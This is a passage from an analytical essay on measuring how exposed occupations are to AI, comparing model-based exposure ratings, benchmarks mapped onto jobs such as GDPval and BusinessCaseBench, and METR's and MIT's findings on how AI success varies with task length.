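Averaging makes a ranking more repeatable. If r is the reliability of one rater, meaning roughly the share of the variation in its scores that other raters would reproduce, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Henseke and colleagues found a reliability of 0.75 for one rater and 0.96 for the panel of nine, as the formula predicts. By the same formula, three raters would give 0.90. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models score Chinese job advertisements. It reports a single-model reliability of 0.81 for exposure to language models, 0.57 for how far AI complements people, and 0.92 for manual skill.

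The formula counts everything the raters have in common as correct, including any mistakes they share. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* acknowledges that a score against such a consensus measures closeness to the other models, not to human judgment.

We have some reason to suspect that the models share a mistake. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the 2023 GPT-4 scores and another widely used index mostly relabel how much thinking a job involves. Ogut and Yin's results suggest the same. They used 232 job characteristics in O*NET to calculate the single dimension along which jobs differ most, which runs roughly from manual work to reading, writing and computer work. This dimension uses no ratings of AI, yet its rank correlation with the four models' combined score was 0.84.

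Much of the raters' agreement could therefore come from recognizing desk work. They could still be right, because language models may well help most with reading and writing. Agreement would be better evidence if it held among desk jobs, where the raters have to judge what AI can do.

### Evidence and open models

In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi propose giving the raters evidence as a different remedy. They collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026 and 19,000 research abstracts. For each task, a search system finds passages that resemble the task and the job description, and a second system ranks them by relevance. A language model then reads the top-ranked passages, along with survey facts about the workplace, and labels the task and gives reasons for the label.

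The researchers tested the labels on tasks where the same model gave different answers with and without the evidence. Automatic judges and people both preferred the label based on evidence in more than 72 percent of these cases. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those labels are more accurate. The automatic judges saw the written reasons as well as the labels, and reasons that draw on news reports can look better even when the label is no more correct.

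News is also systematically biased, because journalists write about some occupations far more than others and companies promote their products. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and they include the workplace facts partly to restrain optimism. An occupation that the press ignores may still get too low a score.

Models' ratings also differ widely when the models are given evidence. In the later index by Mouchel and colleagues, seven open models received the same evidence and instructions, but the highest average score was 1.8 times the lowest (0.369 versus 0.205).

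The 1.8-fold range is narrower than the 3.6-fold range that Yin and colleagues found, though the models and the instructions also differed. A clearer question may matter as much as evidence in reducing disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used a different rubric, under which three models rated how feasible it is to train AI on O*NET tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The models' average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the correlations with the main model's scores were about 0.97. That rubric measures something different, so it can't replace the 2023 one, but the results suggest that models disagree less when they don't have to imagine missing software.

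Open models make ratings easier to reproduce. Anyone can download the same version, read its reasoning and rerun the ratings later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only as a service. Rerunning an open model also reproduces its biases.

### Whether people agree any better

Human raters aren't an obvious solution. People and GPT-4 agreed 65.6 percent of the time in 2023, which is in the middle of the 57 to 73 percent range that *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites for agreement between newer models. But two people might agree more often, or less often, than a person and a model.

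The Austrian survey by Stephany and Lorenz gives a rough idea of how often people agree. On accountants, where 63 percent of the experts said yes, two experts picked at random would agree about 52 percent of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would match. On childcare workers, where 3 percent said yes, they would agree about 94 percent of the time. Predicting ten years ahead is harder in some ways than rating a single task today, so these figures don't transfer directly to the 2023 rubric.

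People and models seem to find some of the same jobs hard to rate, including accounting. The main advantage of adding human raters may be that they make different mistakes from the models, which would help expose a bias the models share.

### When a newer model rates old tasks

The Financial Times reports in *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* that GPT-4 rated economists 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 just over 50 percent and Claude 4.5 80 percent. On average, GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs about twice as exposed as GPT-4 did. This difference does not necessarily measure how much AI improved between the two models.

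However, the 2023 rubric describes one imaginary system, so a rater that strictly followed it would give the same scores regardless of when the rater was built. According to the Financial Times, Yin attributes part of the rise to newer models having learned about recent AI from their training data. If so, some real progress did affect the scores, although it wasn't part of the rubric. But progress in AI can't explain why Gemini 2.5, which came out two years after GPT-4, gave the lowest scores of the four models.

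Widespread use of AI could also raise the scores by itself. Business Today gives the example of financial analysts, who use AI heavily. A future model trained on text about these analysts may associate the job with AI and rate it as more exposed, even if AI has not improved at the work.

Separating AI progress from the effect of changing the rater requires an extra set of ratings. Suppose an old model rates an occupation's exposure to 2023 AI at 0.30, and a new model rates its exposure to 2026 AI at 0.50. If the new model also rates exposure to 2023 AI, at 0.42, then 0.12 of the 0.20 rise comes from changing the rater and 0.08 from better AI. This split is approximate because the new model's training data about later systems may influence its rating of 2023 AI. If that influence raises the rating, 0.42 is too high and the calculation understates progress.

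Dominski and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same three models rate every stage of AI. Henseke and colleagues kept their ratings fixed and applied them to surveys from 2017 and 2023–24. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points, almost entirely because people had moved into different occupations. Because the ratings were fixed, the rise can't reflect a change of rater or progress in AI.

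Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that they can re-estimate it regularly and compare any two editions task by task. If they replace some of the models, they will need the old and new ones to rate the same tasks at least once. Statistical agencies similarly price both the old and new baskets of goods in the same month when they update a price index, so that the switch doesn't look like inflation.

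## Benchmark scores mapped onto occupational tasks

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing raters by testing AI systems instead of asking for ratings. They score the systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and apply the scores to jobs that involve similar work. When a new model comes out, they rerun the benchmark. But someone still has to decide which jobs each benchmark represents, so the method depends on labels too.

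### Three older routes

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the best-known early index of job exposure to AI. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and strategy games, and asked crowd workers how closely each one relates to the 52 human abilities in O*NET, such as oral comprehension. An ability's exposure is the sum of its ten ratings. An occupation's exposure is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one. A 2018 version used measured progress in each application, but the 2021 index weights all ten equally and includes no test results, so it can't be used to track improvements in AI.

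The ten applications also add less detail than they seem to. Rai found that a single factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in them. Although the index came from crowd workers, it has a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's 2023 labels.

In 2020, Michael Webb used patents instead. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. The more often a task's pairs appear in the patents, the higher its score. The method doesn't require anyone to rate the tasks, but researchers still have to decide which patents count as AI and which words mean the same thing. Rai found a correlation of only 0.03 between Webb's scores and the index by Felten and colleagues. The two almost certainly measure different things, though the correlation doesn't show which better measures exposure.

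In 2021, Songül Tolan and colleagues came closest to the current method. They linked 328 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, and the abilities to 59 general kinds of task. But they measured how much research each benchmark attracted, not how well AI did on it. If AI solved a benchmark and researchers lost interest, the jobs linked to it could look less exposed.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, rate AI performance on nine abilities, including language, vision and manipulation, using five levels for each. Because there are so few levels, AI can improve a great deal without moving up, and when it does move up, the estimated exposure of every job linked to that ability changes at once.

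### From a business case to an occupation

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business school cases in eighteen subjects. Linking a question's score to an occupation takes five steps, each of which involves some judgment.

1. The researchers take a question from a case that comes with a solution for instructors. One asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker when it first sells shares. Choosing business cases already limits the results to analysis and advice.
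2. A language model turns the instructor's solution into a checklist, with about 14 items per question. Every item has the same weight, so mentioning a minor risk can earn as much as recommending the right decision.
3. An AI system reads the case and writes an answer. A second model marks each item as satisfied or not, and the score is the share satisfied.
4. A language model labels the question with an O*NET work activity, such as "advise others on business or operational matters", and people review the label.
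5. Each activity with at least three questions gets an average score across three leading models. An occupation's score is the average over the questions that belong to its activities.

The third step is noisy for single questions. On ten answers that three people also graded, the automatic and human scores had a correlation of 0.54. Three different models used as graders all ranked the AI systems in the same overall order, but their rankings matched on only 35 percent of individual questions. This noise has little effect on an average over 615 questions but a large effect on the score for an activity with only three.

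The fourth step can move an occupation's score by ten points. Each detailed activity in O*NET belongs to one intermediate activity. Patel and colleagues labeled every question at both levels, but the detailed activity often doesn't belong to the intermediate activity they chose. Only 13 questions have the intermediate label "analyze data to improve operations", and their average score is 0.93. But at least 96 questions have a detailed label that belongs under that activity, and those average about 0.83.

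Some occupations' scores depend entirely on those 13 questions:

| Occupation | Questions | Score | Relevant activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | 13 | 0.93 | 1 of 4 |
| Actuarial analyst | 13 | 0.93 | 1 of 6 |
| Market research analyst | 13 | 0.93 | 1 of 11 |
| Mortgage loan processor | 8 | 0.84 | 1 of 10 |
| Purchasing coordinator | 117 | 0.83 | 1 of 10 |

The first three occupations have the same score because they share one activity that the benchmark covers. If the researchers had calculated the scores from the detailed labels, all three would have fallen to about 0.83. For market research analysts, the score doesn't measure the other ten activities. Patel and colleagues publish the coverage alongside the scores and call the mapping indicative rather than definitive, which seems right.

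Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 88.4 percent of the checklist on average, and GPT-5.4 satisfied 87.2 percent. Across the 29 activities with at least three questions, averages ranged from 70.9 percent for identifying business opportunities to 100 percent for explaining financial information, which had only three questions. Analyzing business or financial data had 117 questions, while 26 other activities had fewer than three each and were not scored.

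The researchers also found that a question's subject and type (such as numerical or subjective) together explained about 5 percent of the variation in scores, and that nearly half of the variation was between questions from the same case. If scores differ that much between questions about one company, an average for a broad work activity is probably a poor guide to any particular task.

### Work samples that experts judge

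*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is a benchmark that starts from occupations and collects examples of their work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

The language model GPT-4o labeled each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, were digital. The selection therefore relied on yes-or-no labels from a language model and a cut-off, much like the exposure scores that testing might replace.

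Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, and the public set has five per occupation, or 220 in all. A typical task takes an expert several hours.

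Another expert in the occupation compares the human's product with the AI's, without being told which is which, and decides whether the AI's wins, ties or loses. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first results, the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time.

Graders agreed with one another 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half agreement. Two graders who ignored the work and assigned wins, ties and losses at random in GPT-5's overall proportions would agree about 53 percent of the time. The experts were therefore clearly responding to quality, but they still often disagreed.

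A loss also covers work of very different quality. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost. They rated about 29 percent of it as bad or catastrophic and preferred the AI's version in another 23 percent. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so roughly 18 percent of its work was unusable. Its success rate could be given as 39 percent if success means matching an expert, or about 82 percent if it means producing usable work.

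### Counting ties

The headline figure for GDPval adds wins and ties together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives both versions:

| Result against experts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | +32.1 |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | +14.3 |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | +17.8 |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | −32.1 |

Counting ties along with clear wins makes the improvement look more than twice as large as counting clear wins alone. OpenAI doesn't explain why ties became so much more common. The AI may have become good enough that experts couldn't choose, or the graders may have become more willing to call a tie.

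OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as its first model at or above human expert level. The model won far more often than it lost, so that description holds even when ties are excluded. But when some comparisons are ties, an AI that matches the experts scores above 50 percent on wins or ties. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, an AI exactly as good as the experts wins 40 percent and loses 40 percent, so it scores 60 percent. A score of 50 percent would mean that it won only 30 percent and lost 50 percent.

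By April 2026 the scores were much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages can be converted into time savings, the basis of exposure ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's attempt. If the expert starts from scratch whenever the attempt fails, as in the earlier example of a 60-minute task, AI saves time when its success rate is above 0.27 and halves the time when the rate reaches 0.77 (ignoring the few minutes that the AI takes). If wins and ties count as success, GPT-5.2 reduced the average time to 56 percent of the original and GPT-5.4 reduced it to 44 percent. Under the halving rule of Eloundou and colleagues, the average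 GDPval task therefore went from unexposed to exposed between those two models. If only clear wins count, GPT-5.2 reduced the time only to 77 percent. The calculation uses averages, so some tasks would have reached the halving threshold much earlier and others still wouldn't have reached it.

### How much of the work gets tested

GDPval's coverage depends on how finely one divides the work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted how much of O*NET the 220 public tasks touch:

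| O*NET unit | Total | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

The 1,470 tasks must be those of the 44 occupations, because the whole database has more than 18,000. The public set covers about 1 percent of the whole database. Mapping the results at the level of skills can produce a score for almost any job, but only by assuming that AI uses a skill equally well in work that nobody has tested.

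*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, created by Snorkel AI, to the 220 in GDPval. They bring in 36 more occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, for a total of 80, but many of the new occupations can have only two or three tasks each. The new tasks have a median length of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 hours for the GDPval tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues, however, put the GDPval median at 5 hours. Estimates of task length, which other studies use to predict whether AI will succeed, can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same tasks.

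GDPval excludes by design physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software and work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge. Its requests also explain the task fully. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose calling a task complex if it rates high on at least three of four dimensions: the knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks, and how much context it requires. Most GDPval tasks need a lot of knowledge, but they have clear goals and don't depend on other tasks, so many would probably count as simple under this scheme even though they take an expert hours to complete.

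### Plateaus and jumps that come from the mapping

When scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, AI capability seems to level off in every occupation mapped to it. Purchasing agents, actuarial analysts and market research analysts all have a score of 0.93 from BusinessCaseBench, so none of their scores can rise by more than 0.07, however much better AI gets at their work. A chart of these occupations would plot the same benchmark result three times, so their shared plateau might look like stronger evidence than it is.

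The progress of OpenAI's models on BusinessCaseBench has this shape:

| Model | Average share of checklist satisfied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% |

Scores approaching the ceiling, to which Patel and colleagues attribute the slowdown, can't fully explain it. The stricter score, which counts only answers that satisfy every item, rose by just 1.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, to 47.6 percent. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, satisfied every item on 50.9 percent of questions, against 49.6 percent for Sonnet. Progress on this kind of analysis may really have slowed, or the checklists may include points that one instructor happened to mention and that an equally good answer could leave out. All three leading models missed 6 percent of the items.

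GDPval's results also suggest a plateau, and there is better evidence that this one was false. The share of wins or ties rose by only 1.9 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Patwardhan and colleagues had argued that their measure has no upper limit, because researchers can replace the human experts with stronger opponents as AI improves. GDPval-AA, a version run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, compares models by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, lists these ratings but no percentage of wins or ties. GPT-5.5 has 1,494 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748, which by the standard formula means graders would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 81 percent of the time. A job forecast based on the percentages would have shown progress nearly stopping in April, just before a large improvement.

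Ratings on the new scale show which model is better but not how close any of them is to doing the job, and OpenAI's table has no rating for human experts. The two versions also give very different gaps between the same models. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in wins or ties against experts is equivalent to about 175 Elo points, but on GDPval-AA it is 531. Switching from one version to the other partway through a chart could easily create an artificial jump.

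Mapping through broad abilities creates jumps in a different way. Suppose oral comprehension makes up 5 percent of the abilities that judges, nurses and travel agents each need, and better speech recognition raises AI's score for it from 0.2 to 0.8. The exposure of all three occupations rises by 0.03. If they all started at 0.48, they would cross a cut-off of 0.5 together, and the count of exposed workers would suddenly rise by the number of people in all three occupations.

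Better speech recognition could affect judges, nurses and travel agents, since all three jobs involve listening. But a judge weighs testimony, a nurse listens to a patient who is short of breath, and a travel agent takes down a booking. Speech recognition probably helps the travel agent most, and a single score for oral comprehension can't show that. A mapping based on tasks would let the exposure estimates for the three jobs change at different times, but only if somebody had tested AI on the tasks of all three.

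### The case for testing

Patwardhan and colleagues defend testing because data on adoption lag behind what AI can do. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so a forecaster who waits for usage data will see changes late. A test can show that AI is capable of a kind of work before many people use it for that work.

Test scores are also easier to compare over time than ratings. When Patel and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on the same questions, they kept the checklists, the grader and the mapping to occupations the same. The 23-point rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 therefore can't be due to a change of rater, whereas a change in ratings can be when newer language models rate old tasks. People's opinions still shape the mapping, but only once, when the researchers build it.

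GDPval has less of this advantage because experts make new judgments for each model. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader, which agreed with human graders 66 percent of the time, close to the 71 percent agreement between human graders. But it was less reliable on the strongest OpenAI models, possibly because it is based on GPT-5 and models tend to rate their own output more highly.

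A fixed test can also mislead when a new model works differently from its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, even though it did better on the company's overall index and scored about 90 points higher on a separate test of projects lasting several weeks. Astra averaged 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol, which may explain its lower score. An exposure index that relied only on GDPval-AA would have shown 44 occupations becoming less exposed when the newer model came out.

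## Workers grading AI output: sudden jumps or steady gains

GDPval gives one average score for tasks of very different lengths. Two other projects have measured how AI's success changes as tasks get longer, with different results. METR, a nonprofit research group, tested AI on software and research tasks and found that success falls steeply with length. Researchers at MIT had thousands of workers grade AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations, and found that success hardly falls with length. METR's results suggest that AI becomes able to do tasks of a given length suddenly, while MIT's suggest that it improves steadily on tasks of all lengths.

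### METR's steep curve

METR pays professionals, mostly in software, to attempt each task and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI then attempts the same task several times on its own, using software tools, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts these results from the logarithm of the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it.

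In METR's first results, published in March 2025, the best AIs succeeded on nearly every task that took people less than four minutes and on fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that took 15 minutes. The task length at which the best AIs succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

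Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for the steep curve. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-hour task, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 6 percent chance of finishing a four-hour one. Under this rule, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was a quarter as long. Ord noted that nobody knew whether the rule would hold for other kinds of task.

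METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded, not when mistakes happened. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that estimating failure rates inside a task from such data requires assuming that the opening stretch of a long task is like a short task. That assumption failed in a controlled test of two open models on one family of simple tasks. The test is too narrow to refute Ord's explanation, but it weakens the steep curve as evidence for that explanation.

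### MIT's flat curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started with the O*NET task list. GPT-4 picked out the 63 percent of tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to do the work. Forty-one language models wrote the answers, each at most 700 words long.

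One example task asks a waiter whose till has broken to split a table's bill three ways, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. The worker who graded it estimated it would take a person five minutes. Another task, which its grader estimated would take a week, is to design a nine-month program to train future managers at a factory.

The graders were Americans recruited online, with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each confirmed that an example was realistic, graded five models' answers without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43 percent of the responses for failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 grades.

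Grades run from 1 to 9, according to what a manager would think of the answer. Grades of 1 to 3 mean the answer isn't useful, 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing, and 7 to 9 mean it needs no editing. The researchers used each of the top three grades as a cut-off for success.

| Cut-off | Meaning | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | −0.27 |
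| 8 or more | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | −0.26 |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | −0.21 |

The slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. At the lowest cut-off, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 63 percent for one-hour tasks and 57 percent for ten-hour tasks. If Ord's constant failure rate applied, a success rate of 63 percent on one-hour tasks would fall to 1 percent on ten-hour tasks.

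Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, which would lower 63 percent to 37 percent. The difference may be larger still, because the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about −2.3, which would lower 63 percent to 14 percent. The two METR slopes may differ because a single curve fitted to weak and strong AIs together tends to be flatter than each AI's own curve. The MIT curve doesn't seem to have this problem, because the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one.

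The slope also varies between groups of occupations:

| Occupations | Success rate | Average task length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 |
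| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07 |

In 11 of the 22 groups, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero, in some cases mostly because there is too little data. The legal group has only 600 grades, and its slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5, a range that includes the slope for computer jobs. The healthcare practitioner group has more than 5,000 grades, so its flat curve is much better established.

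Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits a rising tide of steady gains. Larger models, however, did much better than smaller ones on short tasks but only a little better on long ones.

### How the cut-off changes the measured pace

Mertens and colleagues studied the pace of progress using the leading models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. They measured how long the failure rate takes to halve and how long models take to achieve the same success rate on tasks twice as long.

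| Cut-off | Time for task length to double | Time for failures to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| 8 or more | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| 9 | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 makes progress look 70 percent faster when measured by task length, but considerably slower when measured by failures. Mertens and colleagues write that progress is "even faster" at the higher cut-offs, but that is true only for the task-length measure.

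The underlying pace of improvement may depend little on the cut-off. At the lowest cut-off, the leading models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year. At that rate, halving failures would take 2.4 years at the lowest cut-off (from 40 to 20 percent) and 3.8 years at the highest (from 73 to 36.5 percent). Both times fall within the ranges in the table. Halving takes longer at the highest cut-off mainly because there are more failures to begin with.

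The doubling times are short because the curve is nearly flat:

doubling time = 0.301 × slope (without its minus sign) / yearly rise in log-odds

The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301. For the leading models the slope was −0.308, which gives 0.23 years, or 2.7 months. In the next table, the yearly rise stays at 0.41 and only the slope changes.

| Slope | Success a year later on a task that starts at 60% | Time for task length to double |
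|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 69% | 8 days |
| −0.31 | 69% | 2.7 months |
| −1.08 | 69% | 9.5 months |
| −2.3 | 69% | 20 months |

AI improves by the same amount in every row. If long tasks are barely harder than short ones, a small improvement lets AI complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

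The MIT researchers also describe their pace as broadly consistent with METR's faster estimates, and it is when measured by doubling times. But if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope is typical of METR's AIs, each doubling adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of success on a given task, and three doublings a year add 2.1, five times the MIT figure. In one year, a typical task could go from 26 to 74 percent success on METR's curve, and from 45 to 55 percent on MIT's. Going from 10 to 90 percent would take about two years on METR's curve and almost eleven on MIT's.

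Even in the "crashing wave" pattern, where AI improves in sudden jumps, it takes a couple of years to go from mostly failing at a typical task to mostly succeeding. That is still fast for someone choosing a career.

### Why the curves might differ

METR's tasks include some that take people only seconds, and AI almost always succeeds at those. The MIT survey has few tasks that short. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99, so these tasks explain very little of the difference in slope between the two datasets.

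METR timed people on most of its tasks, while the MIT graders estimated how long a task would take. Poor estimates would flatten the curve, because some tasks would be labeled longer or shorter than they really are. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by starting with a slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to their graders' estimates. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error was 5.5-fold, which they call implausibly large.

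However, the simulation treats the graders' estimates as correct and adds errors to them. If the estimates already contain the errors, much smaller errors are enough. Random errors shrink a slope roughly in proportion to the share of the variation in log durations that is real, so shrinking −1.08 to −0.27 requires a quarter of the variation to be real and three-quarters to be error. The simulation does this by adding errors with three times the variance of the estimates. Errors already in the estimates need only three-quarters of the estimates' variance, a quarter of what the simulation adds. The typical error is then half as large on the log scale, or about 2.3-fold (the square root of 5.5) instead of 5.5-fold.

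An error of that size is quite believable. In a comment on the critical reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR recalled that only about 60 percent of experts' time estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the measured time. That would make their median error between two- and threefold.

Error is unlikely to account for three-quarters of the variation. The middle 80 percent of the MIT estimates run from half an hour to 25 hours, a 50-fold range. If it did, the true range would be only about sevenfold, though the tasks include both splitting a restaurant bill and designing a nine-month training program. Errors in duration therefore probably explain part of the gap but not all. If the median error were twofold, the true slope would be about −0.5.

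Grading mistakes also flatten the curve. If graders accept 20 percent of bad answers and reject 10 percent of good ones, as in the earlier example, a recorded slope of −0.27 near a 60 percent success rate corresponds to a true slope of about −0.38. Two graders with those error rates would agree 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than the experts in GDPval did.

Grading errors alone could hide a slope of −1.08 only if they were very large, with graders accepting something like 45 percent of bad answers and rejecting 30 percent of good ones. Two such graders would agree 55 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent by chance. But a twofold error in durations, combined with the moderate grading errors, would turn a true slope of about −0.7 into the recorded −0.27.

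Mertens and colleagues write that noise in the grades is unlikely to bias their estimates materially. That would be reasonable for average grades, where random errors tend to cancel out, but not for a yes-or-no outcome. They can't easily measure the bias because only one person graded each example. Having a second person grade even a few hundred examples would help a great deal.

METR's data have errors too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the human time for 29 percent of METR's tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR couldn't get a valid measurement. These errors also flatten METR's curve, so correcting both studies would probably leave a gap between them.

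In both the METR and MIT studies, the AI gets all the information it needs at the start, so self-contained prompts can't explain much of the difference between their results. But METR's AIs work through many steps with software tools, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it, while the MIT models write one reply.

The 700-word limit may matter more for its effect on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues argue that if the limit hurt longer tasks most, it would have made their curve steeper. They also point out that 84 percent of the answers were under 600 words. But spending a week designing a training program involves talking to managers, checking budgets and revising drafts, while a 700-word answer only summarizes a design. A grader can reasonably find that summary good enough to use even though the AI did nothing like a week's work. If long tasks shrink in this way, the curve's horizontal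 axis overstates how much the tasks differ.

Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason may be that METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have definite right answers, while much of the work in the MIT survey doesn't. One wrong line can make a program fail its test, whereas a weak paragraph in a training plan may lower its score by a point on the nine-point scale.

The subject of the work doesn't seem to explain why METR's slope is steeper. Computer and mathematical jobs in the MIT survey have a slope of −0.29, close to the average and far from METR's. If software work inherently produced steep slopes, the slope should have been steep there too. The form of the answer and the way it is scored are more plausible explanations, though nobody has yet had both a program and human graders score the same tasks and compared the slopes.

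### Jumps that task length can't show

A flat curve means that a task's length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. AI could still improve suddenly on individual tasks. In the earlier example, AI masters 20 tasks one at a time, so the average rises smoothly even though each worker sees a sudden change. If the order in which AI masters those tasks is unrelated to their length, the curve will also be flat.

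METR's repeated tests suggest that an AI tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83 percent of the time. METR's fitted curves would predict about 60 percent if attempts were independent.

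The MIT survey can't show whether the same is true of office work, because only five of the 41 models answered each example, and each of those answered it only once. Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models within each group of occupations and found that most groups improved by similar amounts, which is decent evidence against whole fields of work being overtaken at once. They also conclude that AI is unlikely to go from poor to better than workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year, but supporting that would require several attempts at the same tasks by successive models.

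An AI's time horizon can also jump without a jump in its ability, because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. A small improvement can therefore take an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger one. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

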